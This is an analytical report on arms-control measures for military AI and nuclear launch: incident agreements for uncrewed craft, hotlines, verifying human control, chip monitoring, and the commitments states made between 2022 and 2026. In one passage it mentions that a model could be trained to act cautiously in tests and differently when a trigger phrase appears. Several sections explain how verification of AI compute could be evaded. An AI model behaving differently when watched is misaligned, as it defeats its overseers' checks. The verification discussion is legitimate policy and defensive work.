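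Notice of exercises would follow the Vienna Document. A government would announce the dates and area of an exercise, the kinds and approximate numbers of uncrewed systems, and whether they were armed. A neighbour would then be less likely to mistake a large group of drones for the start of an attack. The existing thresholds would need to change because they are based on numbers of troops and tanks, and an exercise with a thousand drones might involve very few of either. As with missile tests, notice gives the other side time to prepare to watch. The more dangerous abuse is to announce an exercise as cover for a real attack, which some Soviet officials feared in 1983.

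### Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft

An autonomous-incidents agreement would set rules for how uncrewed craft behave near another country's forces. The parties would also share information about deployments in disputed areas and keep a military channel open for questions. Horowitz and Scharre saw an advantage in regulating behaviour, because other countries can see whether a drone keeps its distance even though they cannot see its code. The main error to prevent is mistaking a software fault for something the other government ordered.

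*Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) identifies gaps in the present rules. A 2014 memorandum between the United States and China seems to exclude uncrewed ships from its definition of a warship. It discourages crews from shining lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at people, but does not mention blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its controls. It also assumes both ships can talk on the usual radio frequencies. Shugart suggests the United States could close these gaps by declaring, alone or with allies, that it will apply the rules to uncrewed craft. It could also negotiate small amendments with China, or a fuller agreement that includes a signal for a craft that has "gone rogue".

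Such an agreement would oblige navies to admit malfunctions and to stop harassing each other's drones, a practice some of them find useful. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone was lost. Shugart says the fighter's manoeuvres would have broken the 1972 naval agreement if the drone had carried a crew. Extending the rules to drones would therefore have made the violation clear, though he doubts that confidence-building measures would have prevented it. The agreement would also give governments a new excuse, since they could send a drone somewhere on purpose and blame the software.

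Marking is a simpler step that could form part of the same agreement. Paint, lights or a radio broadcast would show that a ship has no crew, so nobody would wait for a captain to answer or try to guess the captain's intentions. According to Shugart, a rival could fairly easily check a craft's position, speed, lights, broadcasts and visible weapons, but could not verify whether it is deciding for itself or following a distant operator. A label reading "uncrewed" is therefore more useful than one reading "autonomous".

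Marking a ship puts its owner at a disadvantage, because a rival can see which ships it can seize without taking prisoners. China seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea in 2016. A rival may also provoke a marked ship to learn how its software reacts. Markings are easy to fake, and a false marking that people trust could be worse than no marking.

### Crisis lines and fail-safe reviews

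When an incident does happen, the two governments need to talk, but several pairs of nuclear-armed states have no hotline between their leaders or militaries, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. CATALINK is a proposed addition to existing hotlines. A message would start at a device called the Puck, and a component called the Broker would choose its route. An always-on network would then relay the message over several radio frequencies and other channels, so that it could still arrive if some of them failed. The equipment would have as few parts as possible, a principle that a 2020 study published by the Nautilus Institute calls "radical simplicity". Simple hardware leaves fewer places to hide a flaw, as with the information barrier that used an old Apple II processor.

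The line would carry short messages between leaders, and its main benefit would be to keep them from mistaking a broken connection for hostile silence. Participating governments would have to pay for the equipment and trust it. The Swiss and German foreign ministries have supported the project, and the European Leadership Network describes it as ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate, which is still some way from use. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes a workshop and crisis exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology held for diplomats and technologists in Geneva in February 2026.

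A hotline network cannot force a government to answer. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. One explanation Shoker and colleagues mention is that Chinese officers worry about being blamed for a mistake or for bringing bad news to their superiors. Shugart thinks Beijing treats hotlines as a reward for good behaviour. A leader can also use a hotline to lie or stall. If three countries share a line, one of them could try to exploit a crisis between the other two.

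A government can conduct a fail-safe review of its own nuclear forces without a response from other states. Gryazin lists what the review should check once AI is involved: whether someone could corrupt the data or the outputs, who is responsible for each decision, and whether people can interrupt an automated process. The government should repeat the review as the technology changes. According to NTI, earlier reviews may no longer be good enough because AI weakens three assumptions they could rely on: that systems behave largely as designed, that engineers can test them adequately, and that human judgement remains central.

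Rivals would learn that a review had taken place, what it covered and perhaps some general lessons, but not the faults it found. This could reduce the fear that a hacker or a software error might launch the other side's missiles. The state under review would have to give independent reviewers access to some of its best-kept secrets and then pay for repairs. A government could abuse the process by holding a superficial review and announcing that all is well.

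### A malfunction near a submarine patrol area

Suppose country A has an unarmed, uncrewed ship mapping the seabed with a towed sonar. A software fault cuts the ship off from its operators, and instead of stopping, it sails into waters where country B's missile submarines patrol. A does not know that the submarines patrol there, because B keeps its patrol areas secret. Relations are tense, but neither country expects war.

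| Time since the fault | Without the measures | With the measures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | A's operators try to reconnect and tell only their own navy | The ship starts to broadcast an agreed signal that it is out of control |
| 30 minutes | B's radar operators see an unknown ship that ignores radio calls | A reports the ship's identity, position and course through the incident channel, and says that it is unarmed |
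| 1 hour | A patrol aircraft photographs the towed sonar, and B's navy suspects a search for its submarines | B's aircraft sees the sonar too, but the ship's markings and course match A's message |
| 2 hours | B jams the ship, which turns sharply, and B takes the turn for an attempt to escape | A agrees that B may stop the ship, and B agrees not to board it |
| 4 hours | B seizes the ship. A sends a destroyer to get it back, and B orders another missile submarine to sea | B's patrol boat has fouled the propeller with a rope, and A's tug is on its way |

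In the first case, each government's reaction makes sense given what it knows. B wants to protect its second-strike force. A sees a foreign navy seize its property, then sees a nuclear submarine leave port. If A's analysts use software that treats submarine departures as a warning sign, A's leaders may receive an assessment suggesting that B is preparing for war.

Most of the difference comes from the message at 30 minutes. It arrives before B's navy has formed a theory about the ship, and B can check every detail in it. A real navy might not send it so quickly. For the first hour, A's officers may not know whether the cause is a fault or a hacker, and they will be reluctant to tell a rival that they have lost control of a ship. An agreement would therefore have to require a report when contact is lost, even if the cause is still unknown.

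The measures would also leave some conflicts unsettled. B cannot ask A to avoid the patrol area without revealing where it is, so B would have to name a much larger area. The ship may also have recorded one of B's submarines. A will want the recordings back, and B will want to open the ship and destroy them. Under the 2014 US-China memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military craft without consent. If two countries extend that rule to uncrewed ships, they should decide beforehand what happens to the data.

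Participants in a workshop that Founders Pledge helped to fund played a game simulating a crisis in the South China Sea in 2030, with many uncrewed craft on both sides. Different groups had different confidence-building measures already in place. Shugart reports that such exercises suggest the measures may be ineffective in a full crisis, when a government may want to use drones because it can risk losing them. The measures are more promising for incidents in calmer periods, such as a ship breaking down.

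### When the information is false

In the scenario, B has only A's word that the ship malfunctioned, and A could be lying. Voluntary reports also contain many errors even when no one is lying. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, are supposed to submit yearly forms about their laboratories and other relevant activities, but Puscas notes that few do so consistently. Some states report no major changes despite large advances in their biotechnology industries. Others send wrong information because they are short of time or their agencies have not coordinated, and each mistake makes the next form less believable.

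A message helps only if an honest sender is more likely to send it than a dishonest one. Suppose that nine in ten intrusions like this are accidents, and that a government whose ship has malfunctioned always reports it. If every government that sends a ship in deliberately also reports a malfunction, B learns nothing from the report, and the chance of an accident is still 90 per cent. Now suppose that the sender must also let B stop the ship. A government whose ship had malfunctioned would agree, but one that wanted its ship to keep spying usually would not. If only one in five of the spying governments agreed, B could be about 98 per cent sure that a ship it was allowed to stop had entered by accident. Agreements should therefore ask for actions that would spoil a deception, as well as for statements that radar or a camera can check.

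False information can do more harm inside an agreement than outside one. Shugart warns that a government might use the other side's violation to justify escalating, and that one broken rule can weaken the rest. India and China had several agreements to keep their border calm, but soldiers still died in clashes there that began in 2020. The agreements may have limited the deaths, since the troops mostly fought with fists and clubs instead of guns. But cooperation has kept breaking down since then.

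The measures differ widely in how much damage a lie could do. A false exercise notice could help an attacker achieve surprise, so the recipient should keep monitoring the other side's forces regardless of what the notice says. A false doctrine paper might mislead a rival's planners for years. Fail-safe reviews are the least vulnerable, because a government that finds and repairs a fault in its own warning system makes accidental war less likely even if no other government believes it.

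## Can a promise of human control over nuclear launch be verified?

A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launches does much less for other countries if they don't believe it. By contrast, a government can make its own warning system safer without convincing anyone else that it has done so. Several nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in charge, but none has offered a way to check. Perry World House notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them.

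Software is the main difficulty because it can be copied any number of times, carried in a pocket and changed as soon as inspectors leave, whereas a missile is in one place at a time and takes months to build. Whether a program advises or decides also depends on what its output controls. Suppose software at a warning centre estimates the chance of an attack and displays the figure to an officer. If a technician also feeds that figure into the equipment that sends launch orders, a machine can make the decision even though the program's code is unchanged.

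Satellites can photograph a command centre's building, aerials and power supply, but not the code on its computers. Random inspection fails because the host can remove a software violation before inspectors arrive. The INF Treaty gave a host nine hours to bring inspectors to a missile site. In that time, technicians could put approved software on every computer in a command centre, and inspectors would find nothing even if they checked every machine. The technicians could switch back the next day.

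Nuclear inspectors can usually measure something physical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of INF inspectors who used neutron detectors to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. They see no equivalent for AI, because methods for interpreting neural networks do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) similarly argues that an inspector in a data centre would find no physical trace of whether a computation was permitted, whereas one at a nuclear plant can measure uranium enrichment.

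### When no level of access works

Inspectors could learn much more if they lived in the command centre, traced every cable and read all the code, but states seldom allow anything like this. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, access must expose cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the inspecting state finds attacking more attractive than keeping the agreement.

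In a simple example with invented numbers, country B promises that no computer can launch its missiles. B would gain 1.5 times as much from undetected cheating as it would lose if caught, so country A needs a more than 60 per cent chance of catching it to deter cheating. But A would be tempted to attack if inspections raised its chance of disabling B's command system by more than 5 percentage points.

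| What B allows | A's chance of finding a forbidden link | Rise in A's chance of disabling B's command system |
|---|---|---|
| A written declaration only | 5% | 0 points |
| A's officers watch a launch drill | 15% | 2 points |
| Inspectors examine one computer room | 40% | 8 points |
| Inspectors trace every cable and read the code | 85% | 30 points |

The declaration and the drill are safe for B but prove too little to A. Full access would prove enough, but it is far too dangerous for B. Intermediate access does not help, because the danger to B passes 5 points well before the chance of detection reaches 60 per cent. B will therefore refuse adequate inspections even if it is keeping its promise. A cannot solve this by promising not to use what its inspectors learn, because B could not enforce that promise.

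Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspections revealed nothing useful to an attacker, the two countries could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could let A see enough to confirm that B was complying. In their account, mistrust prevents arms control only when states also fear that openness would help an attacker even if they comply.

Iraq, for example, had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that protected him. That office also hid the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to want access. But the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

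Morić and Korda think that refusing to cooperate is a good sign of cheating. That may be right for a silo door, since an attacker learns little from seeing it open, but it would be a poor test for a nuclear command post, because an honest government would also want to keep that closed.

Governments can sometimes make the trade-off less severe. The INF negotiators did so partly with a factory sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones. An outside body could also inspect everything and report only whether the state is complying. Both countries would have to trust it to report cheating and to keep out the other side's spies. Spying is a realistic concern, since the United States used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence for itself.

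### Why AI is a hard case

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them, and rated each on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a military use from a civilian one, which depends on how the technology looks, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. If military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is widely used, a closer look reveals more unrelated secrets.

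| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several treaties | Warships: treaties with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern space technology: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". It stalled American and Soviet negotiators in the late 1970s, when they tried to ban weapons that attack satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, so the Soviets kept asking to include the American space shuttle in the ban. The Americans refused, but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify and that inspections could reveal too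 much.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone too, even after governments understand its military effects better. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) compares AI to electricity and describes a complete military ban as unlikely, but restrictions on particular uses as possible. Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating behaviour instead, as the proposed rules for uncrewed ships would, but admit that other states could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable when a drone flies too close to a ship, but it would not help a country that discovered its rival's automated launch system only after missiles had been launched.

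A promise about launch would be easier to verify in one respect than a promise about military AI in general, because the equipment that transmits a launch order does one job and has no civilian use, so inspectors would know what to look for. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Hickey (2024) draws on the INF Treaty to argue that making permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart would help future verification. A government could apply this idea by keeping its launch equipment simple and separate from any system that runs a learned model. Secrecy would still be a problem, because nuclear command posts contain more secrets than almost anywhere else.

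### Four claims that inspectors could test

"Human control" is too vague to inspect. Su and colleagues found that some governments may mean a person "in the loop", who has to approve an action, and others a person "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. States have not specified which actions must stay with people. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that security agreements have to turn the principle into operational safeguards. A government could start with four narrower claims:

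- Two officers in named posts must each take a physical step before a launch order goes out.
- The leader has at least a stated number of minutes to consider an assessment.
- Every assessment that reaches the leader shows which parts came from AI.
- No cable or radio link connects a computer running a learned model to the launch circuits.

A written declaration would be useful for all four. It gives other governments specific claims to test, though it doesn't prove them, and a government that has described its arrangements in detail will find it harder to explain away a discrepancy.

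The obvious way to show that two officers control a launch is to let foreign officers watch a drill in which the crew receives an order, checks its codes and turns its keys. The observers would learn that people can launch the missiles this way, but not whether a computer could bypass the crew. Similarly, a visitor to the bunker of Russia's Perimeter system might meet the crew and watch them work, but would see the same thing if engineers had added a way to launch without them.

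A country that guaranteed its leader ten minutes to decide on a launch would also reveal to an attacker how long its missiles were certain to stay in their silos. It could not keep that guarantee if a missile from a nearby submarine left only seven minutes. Records of past exercises could show how long leaders had, but the country might hand over only the favorable ones, so the other side would have to choose the dates at random. It may be easier to check arrangements that physically slow a launch, such as storing warheads away from their missiles. These give leaders time regardless of what the software does, but they also make the force slower to respond and perhaps easier to destroy.

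Labels are the hardest for an outsider to check, because they appear in documents that no government would show a rival. Engineers could demonstrate a system that labels every AI-written paragraph, and test records could show how often it missed one. But the label disappears if an analyst rewrites the paragraph. This could happen in an ordinary intelligence report, like the one that spread the chatbot error about the Chinese ship's cargo in 2026. Labelling is still worth doing for a country's own leaders.

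The physical break is the most promising of the four because an inspector could check it by following every wire that enters a launch console, without reading any code. Where data has to flow out of the launch system, engineers can use an optical link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so that no data can come back. But inspectors would also have to rule out hidden radio links, and a government would be extremely reluctant to give a rival the wiring plan of its launch system. The break also doesn't ensure that people exercise judgement, since an officer could still type in whatever the computer recommends.

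### Seals, fingerprints and proofs

Some technical methods could strengthen these checks while revealing less. Sealed hardware is the most familiar. Inspectors examine a device, close it with a seal that shows tampering and come back later to check the seal. Many modern chips can also refuse to run software without an approved digital signature. But both countries have to trust the chip, and a manufacturer can hide a flaw in the silicon that nobody can patch. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to check a chip's design and manufacture, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

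A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can practically work backwards from the string to the file. Inspectors could examine a program once in a secure room, keep its fingerprint and later have a computer in the command centre calculate the fingerprint again. A match shows that the computer holds the same file, but not that it is running that file, because a rigged machine could run one program and report the fingerprint of another. The check also doesn't cover the settings or connections that determine whether the program's output is advice or an order. Every legitimate security update changes the fingerprint, so inspectors would have to keep returning or the operators would have to leave old bugs unfixed.

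Zero-knowledge proofs, which physicists have adapted for warheads, were first developed for computation and suit software better. The owner commits to a model by handing over a fingerprint of its parameters, and can then prove mathematically that a particular output came from that model without revealing the parameters or, if necessary, the input. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed almost 15 minutes to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters, about as long as a missile from a nearby submarine might take to arrive. The delay matters less than the proof's limited scope, because the owner could produce the proof afterwards for an audit. The proof shows that a certain computation took place, but it cannot rule out others.

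| Method | Most useful for | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | All four claims | What exactly the state has promised | Whether it is true |
| Demonstration | Who must act | That people can carry out the procedure | Whether a computer can bypass them |
| Test records | Time and labels | What happened on the recorded occasions | Missing records and later changes |
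| Sealed hardware | The physical break | That nobody has opened the device since the inspection | Flaws built in earlier, and other devices |
| Code fingerprint | Labels and the physical break | That a file is the one inspectors examined | Whether the computer runs it, and with what connections |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Labels | That an output came from an agreed model | Whether leaders saw that output or another |

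None of these methods can show whether the inspected system is the one that would be used in a war. Armed forces already keep some radar settings secret and unused until a war begins, and they could do the same with software. The owner could also train a model to behave cautiously in tests and differently when a certain phrase appeared in its instructions.

Inspectors could reduce the problem by choosing equipment at random from units on duty, as they chose missiles under New START. But one hidden link may be enough to break the promise. The United States has 45 underground launch centres for its Minuteman missiles. If one had a forbidden link and inspectors opened five at random, they would have an 11 per cent chance of finding it. Inspecting launch centres would not reveal a link in a headquarters further up the chain of command.

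### Checking chips and data centres

Most recent research on verifying AI agreements avoids the military command post and starts with the computers that train the largest models. Baker, who had compared nuclear and AI verification in 2023, already thought that the problem might be manageable if governments concentrated on hardware and prepared the methods in advance. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six largely independent kinds of evidence:

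- security features inside the chips that record what they do;
- taps on the cables between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- protected channels for whistleblowers;
- interviews with staff;
- ordinary intelligence work.

Much of this is bookkeeping. If inspectors know how many chips a data centre has and how much power they draw, they can estimate how much computation took place. The owner must then declare the work that accounts for it, and inspectors can have some of that work repeated on a computer that both sides trust. An undeclared training run that kept thousands of chips busy for months would leave a conspicuous amount of computation unaccounted for. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such checks, but that cheats could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress.

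Cankaya and colleagues have designed one missing part, a gateway for all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. It records a fingerprint of every message, while the owner stores the messages. An auditor can later pick fingerprints at random and ask for the matching data, which a secure facility checks without showing it to the auditor. The gateway also splits the light in its optical cables so that each side can verify what the other receives without trusting the other's processor. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. The checks would therefore be good protection against large-scale hidden activity, but they would probably miss a single forbidden launch instruction, because the chance falls to about 0.3 per cent if only one record in a million is false.

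Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests video tours of data centres, in which the auditor directs the camera operator, and timing a chip's reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths cannot be more than 200 kilometres from the server. The timing method requires the chip's owner to agree to connect it, and a military is unlikely to let a foreign server send messages to a computer in its nuclear command network.

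Chips outside the system are harder to find. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that, unlike nuclear material, they are not radioactive, so border guards cannot detect them passively. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that the search for hidden computers would fail first as facilities got smaller. They cite Epoch AI research that located facilities holding only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though that search covered only large sites. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 advanced chips.

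At the same rate, a server with eight chips would draw about 8 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower. Such a server can run a capable language model, and software that classifies radar tracks may need much less. An armed force can get either without a large military training run, by training a small model itself or copying a finished one from a company. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap even for civilian research, because violators might use small, secret data centres.

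Baker and colleagues limit their subject to the use of thousands of chips for several months, and note that small models may often be enough for narrow military purposes. Whistleblowers are also less likely in a small, carefully selected military unit than in a company with thousands of engineers. Chip monitoring could therefore support an agreement on how states develop the most powerful models, but it would reveal very little about which programs run on a closed nuclear network.

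### Is an unverified promise worth having?

Jacob Stokes, an Asia specialist at the Center for a New American Security, would extend the promise before solving these problems. Stokes (2025) proposed that Presidents Trump and Xi bring other nuclear powers into the US-Chinese understanding on human control and have their governments work out implementation and verification.

The best argument for this approach is that governments have little to gain by breaking the promise in secret. Leaders generally want to keep the launch decision for themselves. An automatic system can deter an attack only if the enemy knows about it, so a state that built one would have reason to advertise it. Coe and Vaynman's model supports this argument, because it implies that less monitoring is needed when a state has less to gain from cheating. If a government would gain a tenth as much by cheating unnoticed as it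 would lose if caught, a 9 per cent chance of exposure is enough to deter it. Defectors, leaks and intercepted messages might make exposure that likely without inspections.

Sceptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. Vaynman and Volpe regard the convention's verification problems as a serious flaw. Other agreements without inspections have a better record, but they mostly covered things that other countries could see. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is hard to hide. When the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, American officials thought their own intelligence could detect a Soviet violation. A change inside a launch computer, like work in a secret laboratory, would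 be hard for other countries to see.

A crisis can also make breaking the promise more tempting, because leaders who expect an attack to kill them may want their own version of Perimeter. And a country could lose human control without anyone deciding to break the promise. Officials might add software to the warning system one year and to the president's briefing the next, until the president was approving a recommendation that nobody had time to question. They could then sincerely say that a person still made the decision.

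An unverified promise can do some good inside the government that makes it. An engineer ordered to connect a model to launch equipment can object that this would break a public commitment, and a legislature can ask how the armed forces are carrying out that commitment. This depends on officials being free to object, so the promise probably works better in some countries than in others. Rivals would take a much larger risk if they relied on it to judge how fast the other side might launch.

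Governments can also add promises that are easier to observe. In September 2026 an American and a Chinese specialist published joint proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. The proposals start from the 2024 principle of human control, according to The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026). They include putting nuclear systems off limits, requiring human control over major cyberattacks and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI, as The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports. A country whose nuclear network was attacked might at least detect the intrusion, though it could still struggle to tell who was responsible or whether a person had ordered it.

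## What governments have agreed on AI and nuclear weapons, 2022 to 2026

No treaty limits the use of AI in nuclear forces. Governments have instead made political promises, usually in a single sentence of a longer document. These promises share the phrase "human control" but differ in substance.

| Commitment | Who supports it | What people must control | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working paper, 2022 | Britain, France, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use | Political |
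| Declaration on military AI, November 2023 | 58 states by the end of 2024 | No nuclear clause in the final text | Political |
| Seoul "Blueprint for Action", September 2024 | 61 states | The same as in the 2022 paper | Political |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Political |
| US defence law, December 2024 | United States | The execution of a president's order | Statement of policy in domestic law |
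| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | 115 states at the committee vote | Nuclear command systems that include AI | Recommendation |

### Informing, executing and deciding

In the summer of 2022, Britain, France and the United States made the first joint pledge, to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The pledge appeared in a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons and five nuclear-armed ones have promised to pursue disarmament.

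The word "informing" is important because it extends the 2022 promise beyond the decision itself. Suppose a program combines satellite and radar data to estimate that an attack is 91 per cent likely, and the president receives that estimate. The estimate informs the decision, so under the 2022 wording people have to control it, or at least take part in producing it. A promise that covered only the decision would let the program run without human involvement until the president said yes or no. However, the paper did not define "critical", and an officer who glances at the program's output before passing it on might count as involved.

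In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the first version, every signatory would have accepted the 2022 sentence, but the version that other governments endorsed in November left it out. Removing it probably made the declaration easier to sign, since the sentence places no obligation on states without nuclear weapons. The rest of the declaration applies to military AI in general. It says governments should test their systems, train operators to resist automation bias and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Britain and France endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia did not.

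The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first, at The Hague in February 2023, issued a general call to action that both the United States and China supported. The hosts had not invited Russia. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint that repeated the 2022 sentence on nuclear weapons and added that this did not prejudice the goal of a world without them. China did not endorse the Blueprint. Support had shrunk by the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. Neither the United States nor China endorsed it.

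Two months after Seoul, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House wording, quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). China had never joined such a statement before. In May 2024, an American diplomat had publicly asked China and Russia to match the Western pledge, and Russia still has not done so.

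The Lima sentence doesn't cover informing or executing the decision, so a leader who merely approved a machine's recommendation would be keeping the promise. China had just declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint, which used the wider wording, but the Blueprint covered many other subjects and China may have objected to one of those. The two presidents signed nothing in Lima, and Biden left office two months later.

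The American promise has some support in domestic law. In April 2023 members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to ban federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it expired with that Congress. The defence law that Biden signed in December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision. A spending ban would have been stronger, because auditors can trace money and officials who misspend it can face penalties. Still, the policy statement remains in force after Biden leaves office unless Congress votes to remove it.

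### The General Assembly vote

In the autumn of 2025 Mexico led a UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It called for nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control and oversight until those states eliminated their nuclear weapons. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it in December. The resolution is not binding, even on the states that voted for it.

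The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among those opposed. Three of the four had promised human control in 2022, so they can hardly have disagreed with the basic idea. Their votes seem to have had more to do with who set the rules. The four have also opposed General Assembly resolutions on another aspect of how they run their forces, which urge them to take nuclear weapons off high alert. States without nuclear weapons have a large majority in the Assembly, and the nuclear powers prefer to discuss such matters among themselves or in the NPT, where nothing passes without their consent.

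The United States also objected to any international rules on AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" over the technology.

Russia has been the most consistent opponent. In December 2024, it and North Korea cast the only votes against a much milder resolution, which dealt with military AI in general and asked for little more than a report on governments' views. Russia holds that existing international law is enough and that talks belong in a Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons. That group works by consensus, so Russia can block any result. The group also deals with conventional weapons, so moving the talks there would leave out nuclear command.

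Many American allies abstained on the nuclear resolution. They depend on American nuclear weapons for their defence and were reluctant to vote against either the United States or human control.

### A failed conference and an appeal from Rome

The NPT's members could have agreed on common language about AI in nuclear command at their review conference in New York in spring 2026. These conferences work by consensus, and this one ended in May without a final document, as did the previous two, in 2015 and 2022. The treaty's members therefore still have no agreed text on the subject. A final document would have been useful because the treaty's five nuclear states, including Russia and China, would all have had to accept the same wording. It would not have covered India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal.

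The Rome Declaration followed in July 2026. It is an appeal backed by Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts, not an agreement between states, and it commits no government to anything. It came out of an assembly at Castel Gandolfo, near Rome, where the speakers included a scientist from OpenAI and a Chinese nuclear expert from the Carnegie Endowment.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, called the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient in the association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), because governments have not agreed on definitions or on how to hold one another to account. He wants the major nuclear powers to make a joint commitment, preferably a binding one. He also suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions in a command system from leading to nuclear escalation.

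The firebreaks would be software, so a rival would find them about as hard to check as the AI they were meant to restrain. Kimball also suggests moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. That would do more than the firebreaks to protect a leader's time to think, but the American military has resisted it more often than his other suggestions.

### How the United States and China described their September agreement

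The Lima statement did not set up any further talks. American and Chinese officials had met once on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, without announcing a result. Trade negotiators took up the subject again in September 2026, when the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Lonergan reports that the American side proposed a dialogue in which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. China's commerce ministry said that round of talks included the two sides' first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

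Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 and 26 September both governments published what the leaders had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which match closely but not completely.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
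| What the leaders did | "Established" it | Agreed on its establishment |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence." The White House said that the United States and China had agreed to use this name (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese text kept the ordinary term. The difference is mostly a curiosity, although the two governments could one day disagree about whether a fairly simple program in a radar station counts as superintelligence.

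More importantly, China and the United States both wanted the channel but did not present it as part of the same policy. In its account of the leaders' meeting, China added that "AI must be kept under human control" and referred to jointly preventing misuse, according to Lonergan. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

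The summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The AI channel came from finance and trade officials, and it is unclear which of the two channels an officer would use to explain an AI fault at a missile base.

### An incident channel without a list of incidents

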